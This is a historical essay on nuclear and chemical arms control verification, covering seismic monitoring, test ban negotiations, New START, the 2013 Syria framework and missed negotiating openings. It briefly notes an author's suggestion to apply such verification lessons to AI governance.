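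The other members saw this as good evidence that Moscow had become more willing to accept monitoring. Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to Soviet tests in August 1985 was earlier evidence of the same change. But an opening for talks had not yet arrived. The United States went on testing until 1992, and negotiations on a comprehensive ban began only in 1994.

### What the test ban negotiators took over

In December 1993 the Conference on Disarmament decided that the coming negotiations would take the group's work into account. In March 1994 members of the group presented their plan for the third test. The negotiators realised that they could transfer the test's data centre and software directly to the treaty's future organisation and save a lot of money. Most of the 50 main seismic stations in the treaty came from the test network. The group also proposed the supporting network, which had 120 stations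 after the negotiators made small changes.

The treaty uses three other kinds of sensor, which detect radioactive particles and gases, very low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the oceans. Countries had shared little knowledge of these, so the experts had to establish during the talks what each could do. They still agreed on 80 radionuclide stations, 60 infrasound stations and 11 hydroacoustic stations. The lack of earlier work became obvious afterwards, when no existing infrasound array was suitable and the treaty's organisation needed 60 new ones. The negotiators left out satellites and sensors for the flash and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion, because few countries had shared experience with them and a dedicated satellite system would have been very expensive.

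The negotiators could therefore agree on a sensor without years of joint testing. But seismology covered underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty had left out, and the experts of 1959 had too little shared data to settle that subject. Negotiators starting from scratch in 1994 probably could not have designed a global seismic network and data centre in two and a half years. The political climate had also improved since 1959. Russia, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing, and Ringdal and colleagues themselves give part of the credit to many countries' strong wish for a treaty.

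The group could do nothing about the treaty's most disputed article, which requires 44 listed countries to ratify before the treaty takes effect. Eight had not ratified by 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates although the treaty is not in force. It was only partly complete when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but its automatic system reported the explosion within an hour. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests.

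### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

A narrower dispute concerned the size of Soviet explosions. In 1974 Washington and Moscow had agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and for years some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old and stable rock that carries seismic waves well. The rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs much of their energy. Richards and Zavales cite formulas that seismologists later worked out for typical explosions at the two sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

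- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for the Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the geology but disagreed about whether it explained the largest Soviet readings.

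In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's specialists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the yield is calculated from the wave's speed, so the measurement does not depend on how well distant rock carries seismic waves. The two explosions had similar yields, but one Norwegian station recorded the Nevada test at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet test at 6.9, a signal roughly sixty times as strong. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR also estimated the Soviet yield from a different type of seismic wave, and its result was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

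Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy over yields then disappeared. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed each to use the method at the other's sites, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used that right there.

### Practising warhead dismantlement

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from sharing weapon secrets with Norway and Norway from seeking them, so they used a mock weapon. They swapped roles for a week in Norway in June 2009, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed country and British specialists playing the inspectors.

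The inspectors tracked the object and its parts with tags, seals and video cameras. At several stages they checked for radioactive material with a simple device the two countries had built together, which showed only a pass or a fail. Both governments concluded that inspectors should be able to keep reliable track of a warhead once the equipment was mature. But none of their methods could confirm that the object had been a weapon. American laboratories face the same gap with their own devices. A second exercise, at a British weapons site in 2010, showed how much the host's safety and security rules can restrict inspectors. Sweden and the United States joined the work in 2015.

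The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification is larger, with 25 member countries by 2021. The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, founded it in 2014. Its model divides the end of a warhead's life into 14 steps, from removing the warhead from its missile or aircraft, through storage, transport and dismantlement, to disposing of its parts. For each step, the members ask what inspectors would need to know and which tools they could use to find out. They have tried out some of the procedures in exercises with mock warheads.

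No agreement has used either project, because no treaty yet requires a country to dismantle warheads under inspection. Russia and China are not members of the partnership, so, unlike the seismologists' work, it builds technical understanding mostly among countries that already trust each other. It can still train specialists and find problems early.

VERTIC (2019), a London verification organisation, proposed a permanent scientific group on disarmament modelled on the Geneva seismologists, and planned consultations in four regions. Norway promoted a similar idea at the United Nations, where two temporary expert groups on disarmament verification have met. The second finished in May 2023 after almost two years, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Director Andreas Persbo Participates in the 4th Session*. Its members took part in a personal capacity. Both groups mainly held discussions,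 whereas the seismologists could run worldwide tests.

### Channels that stay open

Washington and Moscow have also kept permanent channels for routine messages. Under a 1987 agreement, each runs a nuclear risk reduction centre that is staffed around the clock and exchanges messages in set formats. According to GAO, the American centre, in the State Department, handled New START notifications. The centres reduce the chance that one side will mistake a missile test for an attack and give officials a reliable way to reach each other, but they do not negotiate.

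New START has ended, but the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres still exist, at least formally, because the 1987 agreement that created them has no end date. Neither does a 1988 agreement to give advance notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send these launch notices. The centres now handle far fewer messages because the treaty's own notifications and data exchanges have ended.

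The commissions that handle complaints under a treaty can be especially useful when other talks stop. The commission created by SALT I kept meeting after the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in 1983. But a commission depends on its treaty. New START's commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the next session in November 2022, shortly before it was due to open in Cairo, and the commission lost its purpose when the treaty expired.

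One technical forum still brings the rivals together. The commission preparing for the test ban treaty meets in Vienna, and the United States, Russia and China have all signed the treaty. The commission has a working group on verification and holds scientific conferences, including one in September 2025 at which Console gave the talk on the Geneva group's history. It keeps some specialists in contact, but it covers nuclear testing, so it cannot replace a commission on missiles and warheads.

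Track two meetings bring together scholars, scientists and retired officials. In track 1.5 meetings, serving officials also attend informally. Neither kind depends on a treaty, so both can continue during a freeze. American and Chinese scholars and former officials, for example, met in Shanghai in March 2024 for their first such nuclear talks in five years. Participants can try out ideas that a government is not ready to propose. But they cannot commit their governments, and the other side may not know whether an idea has official support.

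Track two contacts have occasionally produced practical work as well as talks. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were working there that July, two years before the official experiment. Their work showed that Moscow would now allow foreign instruments near one of its most secret sites, although the scientists could not set the terms of a treaty.

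### The case against expert groups

Technical talks can give governments an excuse to avoid a decision. Nikita Khrushchev at first rejected the 1958 conference of experts because he thought a test ban was a political matter. Dwight Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. Moscow took this to mean a treaty would follow, while Washington meant the experts would determine whether a treaty was feasible. The delegations reflected the misunderstanding. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, but the Americans sent scientists and three fairly junior State Department observers. Ford (2020), in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, complained that technical questions in this field sometimes hide "unwisdom behind a technocratic façade".

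The history of the test ban partly supports this. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also negotiated on a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed to agree, although the Geneva group had published its design in 1978. Better monitoring did not produce a decision, but there is little sign that the group delayed one, since the nuclear powers were testing to develop new weapons.

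Experts can also make a dispute worse. After 1958, Moscow saw each new American finding as a way out of the agreement. Soviet experts refused to consider the new data because they did not come from the seismometer model the conference had specified. They also had better objections, such as that fewer than thirty of the stations had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The theory about cavities was correct in principle, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

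The 1988 experiment had the opposite effect, probably because both sides measured explosions at both sites and stations in other countries could check the results. In 1959 the Soviet experts had been looking at American measurements of American explosions. The Geneva group avoided trouble by setting aside the hardest judgement, which was how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It had still not addressed this fifteen years after it started. The treaty later left that judgement to each member state, so governments can still disagree about a suspicious signal.

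Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, calls the Geneva group an imperfect model for AI because twenty years is too long for a technology that changes every few months, and because the group could rely on existing arms control institutions. He recommends short rounds of testing that governments can revise, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Each round would measure what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

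Much of the twenty years, though, was spent waiting for governments. The seismologists needed only 19 months to produce their first design, and the field tests of 1984 and 1991 each took two months or less. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their joint experiment in December 1987 and finished it nine months later. Preparation was slower, and the second test, which the group agreed in 1987 to hold, did not run until 1991.

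Seismologists also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. The United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting nuclear explosions by 1970, and the data centre for the third test cost about $30 million a year. Their subject was also stable. Rock carries seismic waves today much as it did in 1976, and only the computers and communications changed, though even those changes forced the group to revise its design in 1989. With AI, new training methods could make a monitoring test out of date within months. A similar group would have to repeat its tests regularly, and would probably need permanent staff and funding instead of the voluntary national contributions that the seismologists relied on.

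## Agreements reached quickly and what had been prepared

Four times between 1991 and 2013, Washington and Moscow reached agreement within days or months. START, by comparison, took six years to negotiate, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). The four quick agreements had very different amounts of preparation behind them, so they give some idea of what a government needs in advance and what it can improvise.

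Each case in the table starts at the first clear sign that a leader or senior minister wanted a deal or thought one possible. For 1991, the National Security Archive (2016) takes the first date from a memoir by Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the second from a White House record of a telephone call. The date of the Syrian agreement comes from its text.

| Agreement | Starting point | Agreed | Time taken | Carried out |
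|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear initiatives | 5 September 1991, when George H. W. Bush asked for proposals | 5 October 1991 | 30 days | United States by 2003, Russia probably by 2006 or 2007 |
| Moscow Treaty | November 2001, when George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Texas | 24 May 2002 | About six months | In force from 2003 until New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 1 April 2009, when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev met in London | 8 April 2010 | Just over a year | In force from February 2011, limits met by February 2018 |
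| Syria framework | 9 September 2013, when John Kerry raised the idea in public | 14 September 2013 | Five days, including three of talks | Declared chemicals out of Syria by June 2014 |

The New START negotiation can also be dated from other starting points. *Negotiating the New START Treaty*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gottemoeller's book about the talks, gives their length as 15 months, which would put their start at Obama's inauguration.

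### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it made American officials worry about who would control thousands of short-range nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. On 5 September President Bush told his National Security Council that he wanted a "handful" of proposals. On 27 September he telephoned Gorbachev and then announced the proposals on television. The United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take bombers and some long-range missiles off alert.

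Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later, without any negotiating sessions between the two governments. He also promised to halt nuclear tests, reduce the army by 700,000 troops and destroy some kinds of weapons that Bush planned only to store.

Bush's advisers needed only three weeks to prepare their proposals because most of the ideas were old. Gorbachev had proposed eliminating short-range nuclear weapons in 1987 and had raised the issue of naval weapons with American leaders in 1988 and 1989, according to the National Security Archive. The Americans had turned him down. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that NATO had already called for talks on short-range weapons in Europe, and that Brent Scowcroft had argued since the mid-1980s for banning nuclear cruise missiles from ships.

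The American armed forces were ready to go further than Bush did. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff first prepared a package that would have eliminated every shorter-range nuclear weapon at sea. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage. Other parts of the initiative required little new action because they were already under way. The Senate had voted to stop several of the weapons programmes that Bush cancelled, and the Soviet military had begun moving short-range weapons out of most of the republics.

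Both sides could also call on people who had just negotiated START, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July. Viktor Karpov, a veteran arms control negotiator, took part in the first Soviet discussions of Bush's offer. On 6 October, the day after Gorbachev's reply, an experienced American delegation led by Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department met the chief Soviet START negotiator, Alexei Obukhov, in Moscow. START had also given each government figures for the other's forces. The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, a US intelligence paper of 31 October, compared Gorbachev's promises with data exchanged in September 1990 and concluded that some of the 503 missiles he was taking off alert had already been deactivated.

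But the initiatives needed little from these experts, because each president was giving orders to his own forces. The Moscow talks made no progress where one side's step depended on the other's. Bush wanted both countries to give up all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Soviet negotiators replied that this would leave the United States with twice as many strategic warheads, since it kept more of its warheads on submarines. The two governments did not agree on such a ban until START II in January 1993.

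The presidents had also not defined "central storage", where they promised to move some weapons. Washington took this to mean sites far from the bases where the missiles, ships and aircraft were. Moscow meant any site run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, and many of these are on military bases, including naval ones. Neither president said how many weapons he was starting with. Russia later reported cutting its short-range weapons by 75%, but Sokov and Potter point out that the figure means little without a starting total. If an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet weapons in 1991 is right, more than 5,000 were left.

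Inspectors could not check whether either country carried out the initiatives. In November 1991 the CIA doubted that Gorbachev could keep his promises, according to an excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media. Both countries missed their deadlines, partly because they could not dismantle warheads fast enough. In 2004 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, but in 2018 it described them as still fully relevant. Sokov and Potter nevertheless judge them a success, because the two countries cut their short-range arsenals by at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty has achieved, and dismantled most of those weapons.

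Gorbachev had also offered to negotiate a binding, verified treaty on short-range weapons. The United States was not prepared to do so, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist less than twelve weeks after his offer. Nobody could have written such a treaty in that time, and no instrument then available could have confirmed what was in storage. The experts who met in Moscow might have agreed on a definition of central storage and exchanged starting totals within days or weeks, but the American side did not want to turn unilateral steps into a negotiation. When Soviet officials asked about sharing information on how each country would destroy its warheads, the Americans replied that the steps were unilateral.

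### The Moscow Treaty of 2002

George W. Bush hoped to repeat his father's method. At his Texas ranch in November 2001, he told Putin that the United States was ready to cut its nuclear arsenal by two-thirds and suggested doing so without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a binding treaty. They compromised on a treaty so short that Sokov and Potter compare it to a joint statement. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and included no inspections or data exchanges of its own.

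Negotiators could leave these out because START was still in force, so its inspectors continued to visit missile bases and the two governments continued to exchange data. However, START's measures did not fully suit the Moscow Treaty, which was meant to limit the warheads actually deployed. START counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, and the total did not match the number deployed.

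The Moscow Treaty relied on START for verification, but START expired on 5 December 2009, while the Moscow Treaty was due to run until the end of 2012. For the 14 months before New START took effect, neither government had inspection rights under any treaty limiting strategic weapons. Many Russian experts later thought Putin had made a mistake by accepting an agreement as thin as the Moscow Treaty.

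### New START

The parties to START met in Geneva in November 2008 to consider extending the treaty but put off the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *START Decision Put Off to 2009*. The incoming Obama administration therefore had less than eleven months before the treaty expired. On 6 March 2009 Hillary Clinton and Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, announced that they wanted a replacement by the end of the year. In London on 1 April, Obama and Medvedev formally ordered negotiations to begin. The Senate confirmed Gottemoeller two days later, and she first met her Russian counterpart, Anatoly Antonov, in Rome on 24 April.

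The talks started slowly. *START Follow On Sessions* (Lewis, 2009) lists meetings of negotiators or experts on only 14 days between 24 April and 24 July. In July the presidents signed an outline of the treaty. Later the teams worked under such pressure that the exhausted Russian delegation once refused to continue without a break in Moscow. According to The Foreign Service Journal, a volcanic eruption in Iceland then closed European airports, so the Russians had to keep working in Geneva. The airports closed about a week after the presidents signed the treaty, so the teams were presumably still finishing its technical annexes.

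Gottemoeller had served on the START delegation in 1990 and 1991, and she already knew Antonov from her years at research organisations. In her book, quoted in The Hill, she calls their acquaintance "one important factor" in the speed of the talks, because they did not have to get to know each other first. She could also adapt START's text and verification rules with help from the former inspectors. In *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution* (2010), Gottemoeller and Miller, who was then a senior Pentagon official, credit these inspectors with ideas for improving inspections.

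The American position was less ready. The Pentagon was reviewing the country's nuclear forces during the talks, and Miller said this review determined the American position on the main limits. Pentagon staff could still answer specific questions, such as whether the United States could accept the treaty's ban on converting missile silos into launchers for missile defence interceptors. The United States had converted a few silos in California at high cost, and before accepting the ban, officials worked out that building new ones would be far cheaper. They could then agree to a term Moscow wanted without giving up anything the armed forces were likely to need.

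The White House made Gottemoeller's job as negotiator needlessly harder by not giving her the rank of ambassador, because other governments treat rank as a sign that a negotiator can speak with authority, according to the Arms Control Association.

Even with this help, the two sides missed their deadline by four months. Senator Jon Kyl, who later voted against the treaty, complained in November 2009 that the negotiators had hardly discussed what would happen when START expired. Kyl (2009) also cited press reports that negotiators had only just begun to look at verification. Ratification took another eight months, during which the Senate held 18 hearings and sent the administration nearly 1,000 written questions. By December 2010, American inspectors had been unable to visit Russian missile bases for a year.

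The negotiators also left shorter-range weapons out of the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010) attributes this to a lack of time. But the presidents had excluded these weapons before the talks began. In May 2009 Gottemoeller told Interfax (2009) that the presidents' instructions from London focused on strategic offensive weapons. Verification was also an obstacle because most shorter-range weapons are in storage.

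Obama planned to address shorter-range nuclear weapons in the negotiation after New START. In December 2010, two Republican senators proposed an amendment that would have required talks on these weapons within a year of New START's ratification, according to the Congressional Record. The amendment failed, and no treaty on shorter-range weapons followed. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, which GAO cites, estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 of them. When Obama proposed in 2013 to lower New START's warhead limit by about a third, Russia refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

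It is unclear what the United States lost by postponing the issue. If Russia had been willing to limit shorter-range weapons in 2009, leaving them out was a major missed opportunity. But Russia has many more of them than the United States and little reason to give up that advantage without major concessions in return. A broader negotiation might have failed, leaving no agreement on strategic weapons either.

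### The Syria framework of 2013

On 21 August 2013, a chemical weapons attack killed many people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces in response. At a press conference in London on Monday 9 September, Secretary of State Kerry asked aloud whether Bashar al-Assad could be disarmed quickly, then said he did not see how. Russia took up the idea the same day. By Saturday morning, American and Russian arms control experts were going through a draft beside a hotel pool in Geneva, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Kerry and Lavrov announced the agreement a few hours later.

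*Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2013) shows that the two sides already shared an estimate of the type and quantity of Syria's weapons. In earlier consultations, officials from the two countries' national security councils had also drawn up a "universal matrix", which the framework adopted as the basis for a plan. Without this work, the experts could easily have spent the three days arguing about what weapons Syria had.

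The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined on the day of the agreement, already contained definitions and basic inspection rules, so they did not need to write those either. Its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), employed trained inspectors, so nobody had to create an inspection agency as the United States had done in 1988. The framework mainly added deadlines and wider access. Syria had to hand over a full list of its weapons within a week and let inspectors visit any site. Inspectors were to complete their first visits by November, and all of Syria's chemical weapons were to be gone by mid-2014.

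Kerry and Lavrov left the harder practical questions for later. They agreed that the largest possible quantity of weapons should leave Syria for destruction, "if possible", but did not say where the weapons would go or settle how the OPCW and the United Nations would divide the work. The Trench's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, an annotated commentary, warned that the two organisations might need to negotiate their own agreement. On 27 September the OPCW's governing council approved detailed procedures, and the UN Security Council (2013) adopted a resolution supporting the framework.

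American engineers had started working on how to destroy chemical weapons before anyone knew there would be a deal. In February 2013 a government team began designing the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System, a portable plant that breaks down chemical agents with hot water and other chemicals. The team had a working prototype by the summer, and could move this quickly because the United States had used the same chemistry to destroy part of its own stockpile.

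When no country would accept Syria's most dangerous chemicals, the Pentagon put two of these plants on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. In the summer of 2014 the crew neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea in roughly six weeks. Nobody had planned to use a ship when the design work began. If engineers had started designing the plant only after the Geneva agreement, the chemicals would probably have stayed in Syria or in temporary storage for several more months. Kerry and Lavrov could have reached their agreement without the equipment, because they had left open how the weapons would be destroyed.

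By the end of October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared, and Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. But Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to investigate the gaps, and Syria amended its declaration many times over the next decade. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW began seeking access to more than 100 other sites that might have been part of the programme.

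Haste does not fully explain this failure. Another month of talks in Geneva would not have revealed what Syria was hiding, because inspectors had to enter the country first. The government would probably have hidden weapons under a slower agreement too. The framework still removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war, although it could not guarantee that nothing was left.

### Whether preparation made the difference

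Successful cases can make preparation look more effective than it is. Governments with experts and detailed plans have also failed, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in their comprehensive test ban talks from 1977 to 1980. All four quick agreements also had strong support from leaders. Bush and Gorbachev feared losing control of nuclear weapons, and Moscow wanted to prevent American air strikes on its Syrian ally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) observed that Russian support had been hard to imagine even a week earlier. The estimates and inspection rules already existed, so they cannot explain such a sudden change.

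Political pressure also helped during New START. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, instructions from the top discouraged officials from stalling or raising new issues. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*, Gottemoeller called the early deadline "absolutely vital" to the treaty's success.

An agreement's scope also affects how long it takes to negotiate. The Moscow Treaty fits on about two pages, while New START and its protocol run to more than 180. New START's negotiators had fewer open questions to settle than START's, so the difference between its one year of negotiation and START's six exaggerates the benefit of experience.

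The value of preparation is clearest in verification, which usually takes longest to develop. The negotiators of the Moscow Treaty relied on START's verification, and those of New START adapted it. For Syria, officials used the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1991 initiatives had no verification. None of these four negotiations produced a verification system from scratch. The 1963 test ban was also negotiated quickly, but it covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance.

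New START is especially informative because the same two presidents were in office throughout the talks. If the press reports that Kyl cited were right, the delegations wrote most of the verification rules in about five months. They were revising rules that had taken their predecessors years to write and that both sides' inspectors had used. The presidents' support alone probably could not have produced such detailed rules so quickly.

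Another possible explanation is that START's text contained a political concession as well as technical knowledge. Moscow had accepted American inspectors at its missile bases years before, so Gottemoeller did not have to win that argument again. Negotiators who reuse an old text may save time mainly because their predecessors settled the hardest political questions. If so, well-trained staff would help much less in a field where the rivals had never agreed to inspections.

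The advantage of building on an earlier agreement also weakens once that agreement expires. Albertson warned in 2025 that after New START ended, a short treaty like the one signed in 2002 would have no underlying agreement to provide verification. Diplomats could copy New START's wording, but the legal rights it created would have ended. Albertson expected Moscow to argue that its secrecy laws prevented it from sharing nuclear data without a binding treaty, and he did not think Washington would admit Russian inspectors to its bases without one. Even a team that remembered how the old inspections worked could not carry one out until the two countries had negotiated and ratified a new treaty.

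## Missed openings and their causes

An opening was missed only if both governments would have accepted some common terms but failed to agree because something identifiable was missing. People tend to call a failed negotiation a missed chance when the failure had bad results, but bad results do not show that a deal was possible.

Suppose one country would sign a test ban only if it allowed at least five inspections a year, and its rival would accept up to six. Five or six would suit both. If their talks fail anyway, perhaps the negotiators never discovered the overlap, or one government had not worked out its minimum. But if one country needs seven inspections and its rival will allow only three, no number suits both. A better delegation would then help only if it could change a leader's mind.

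Governments hide the terms they would really accept, so evidence of a missed opening has to come from what leaders offered at the time, what they signed soon afterwards and what their own records show. Governments can lack staff, an agreed position, verification tools, contacts or the will to reach a deal. It helps to ask whether a deal would have been likely if they had had what was missing, such as a physicist or another six months. Talks that failed because governments never had the will to reach a deal were not missed openings.

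### Three inspections or seven, 1963

In late 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all said they wanted to ban nuclear tests everywhere. Underground tests were still the obstacle. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but Nikita Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would use the visits to spy.

That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would settle for about that many. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. In February 1963 Washington lowered its demand to seven, and in April Khrushchev complained to an American visitor that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and now looked foolish. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

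Neither number came from a seismologist. The 1958 estimates had ranged from 20 to 100 unexplained events a year. If a country hid secret tests among those events and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random, these would be their chances of visiting at least one test site:

| Unexplained events a year | Secret tests among them | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
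| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |

Three inspections among 20 unexplained events would work better than seven among 100. The governments were therefore arguing about the number of inspections when the number of unexplained events mattered more, and only better seismology could reduce that number. Real inspectors would have improved their chances by picking the most suspicious events, but they would also have had to find evidence at the site.

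Even with better instruments, the two leaders would still have had to decide what to accept. Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that "adequate" verification is a political choice. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion, because instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. A president who thinks a single secret test would gain Moscow very little might be satisfied with a 15% chance of catching it, while a senator who thinks one test could be decisive would reject the same figure.

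In early July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, went to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first, but Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections. The negotiators turned to the narrower treaty and finished it between 15 and 25 July. They worked quickly partly because Washington and London had presented a draft of such a treaty in Geneva the previous August. The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

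There is little sign that both Khrushchev and Kennedy could have accepted a compromise of five inspections a year. Khrushchev had stopped offering any inspections. The American Joint Chiefs opposed a comprehensive ban, and 34 senators had backed a resolution in May for a ban that excluded underground tests. Kennedy would have struggled to win two-thirds of the Senate for anything broader.

The comprehensive ban probably failed mainly for lack of will. Poor tools made this worse by giving opponents in both countries a respectable argument against the ban, and poor contacts did too, because the confusion over Dean's remarks left Khrushchev feeling cheated. An agreed record of that conversation might have spared him the embarrassment, but without the confusion he might not have offered any inspections at all.

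### Multiple warheads, 1968–1970

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Washington and Moscow planned to announce a summit on strategic arms five days later, but Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia the night before. By the time SALT opened in November 1969, after Nixon's long policy review, the Americans had been testing MIRVs for 15 months, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested a true one. In Vienna in April 1970, each side proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject.

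| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

The American proposal would have let the United States keep what it had learned from its tests and stockpile the warheads, while Soviet engineers could never have tested theirs. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and Washington could not have checked the ban by satellite.

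A ban on flight tests would have been the easiest part of a MIRV ban to verify, because a country has to fly a new MIRV many times before it can rely on it, and American radars and ships could watch the warheads come down. Gerard Smith's agency, ACDA, thought this monitoring would be enough. The Pentagon insisted on inspectors as well, although Moscow was sure to refuse them. Neither government offered to ban tests, production and deployment together without inspections. The American air force put its first MIRVs into silos in June, and by August Washington had dropped the ban from its proposals.

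The United States had enough staff and good analysis, and it could have monitored a test ban reasonably well. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. But Smith had argued for a broad agreement in 1969, and Kissinger did not act on Smith's advice.

Moscow may not have been willing either. In Helsinki, its delegation had said little about MIRVs, and its engineers wanted to catch up. By 1970 there were probably no terms that both governments would have accepted.

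If anyone missed an opening, it was in the summer of 1968, before the first American test flight of MIRVs. Neither country had a lead in testing then, so a test ban would have treated them equally. A ban would also have fitted the later limits on missile defences, since Washington justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences that the ABM Treaty restricted in 1972. But the proposal that Halperin and his colleagues were finishing that summer did not restrict MIRVs, so Washington had no negotiating position that covered the new weapon before the armed forces started testing it. The evidence for a missed opening is thin, because nobody asked the Soviet government whether it would have agreed to a ban.

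### North Korea's missiles, 2000–2001

American and North Korean officials began meeting about missiles in 1996. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan, and in September 1999 it agreed to stop long-range tests while talks continued. The talks sped up in October 2000. A senior North Korean general visited Bill Clinton in Washington, and two weeks later Madeleine Albright spent two days with Kim Jong Il in Pyongyang.

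The following March, The New York Times outlined a possible deal. North Korea would stop producing, testing and deploying missiles with a range of more than about 300 miles, and would stop selling missiles and missile technology abroad. In return, other countries would launch its satellites, and it would receive aid worth several hundred million dollars a year, in goods rather than cash. Clinton would visit Pyongyang to conclude the agreement.

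The negotiators had still not agreed on what would happen to the missiles North Korea already had, or on how to verify the limits. Satellites could detect test launches, but checking production and existing missiles would have required inspectors, whom North Korea resisted. American experts tried to settle the details in Kuala Lumpur in early November, but their North Korean counterparts had little authority and wanted to leave the main decisions to a meeting between Clinton and Kim. Clinton's advisers did not want him to travel without knowing what the trip would achieve. The presidential election was in dispute until mid-December, and on 28 December Clinton announced that he had run out of time.

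On 6 March 2001 the new secretary of state, Colin Powell, said the Bush administration planned to "pick up where President Clinton and his administration left off". The next day Bush told the visiting South Korean president that he was sceptical of Kim and doubted that anyone could verify an agreement. His administration reviewed its policy until June, then asked for talks that would also cover North Korea's conventional forces. The missile talks never resumed. North Korea launched no long-range missile until July 2006, and it tested a nuclear weapon that October.

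The United States was well prepared for its missile talks with North Korea. Robert Einhorn, who led the American side, had years of experience, some of the specialists stayed in government after Clinton left, and the two governments had been in contact at every level. But they had not agreed on verification terms, and the new president did not want to continue the talks. Whether another three months under Clinton would have produced a treaty depends on how much inspection Kim Jong Il would have allowed, and he may not have decided that.

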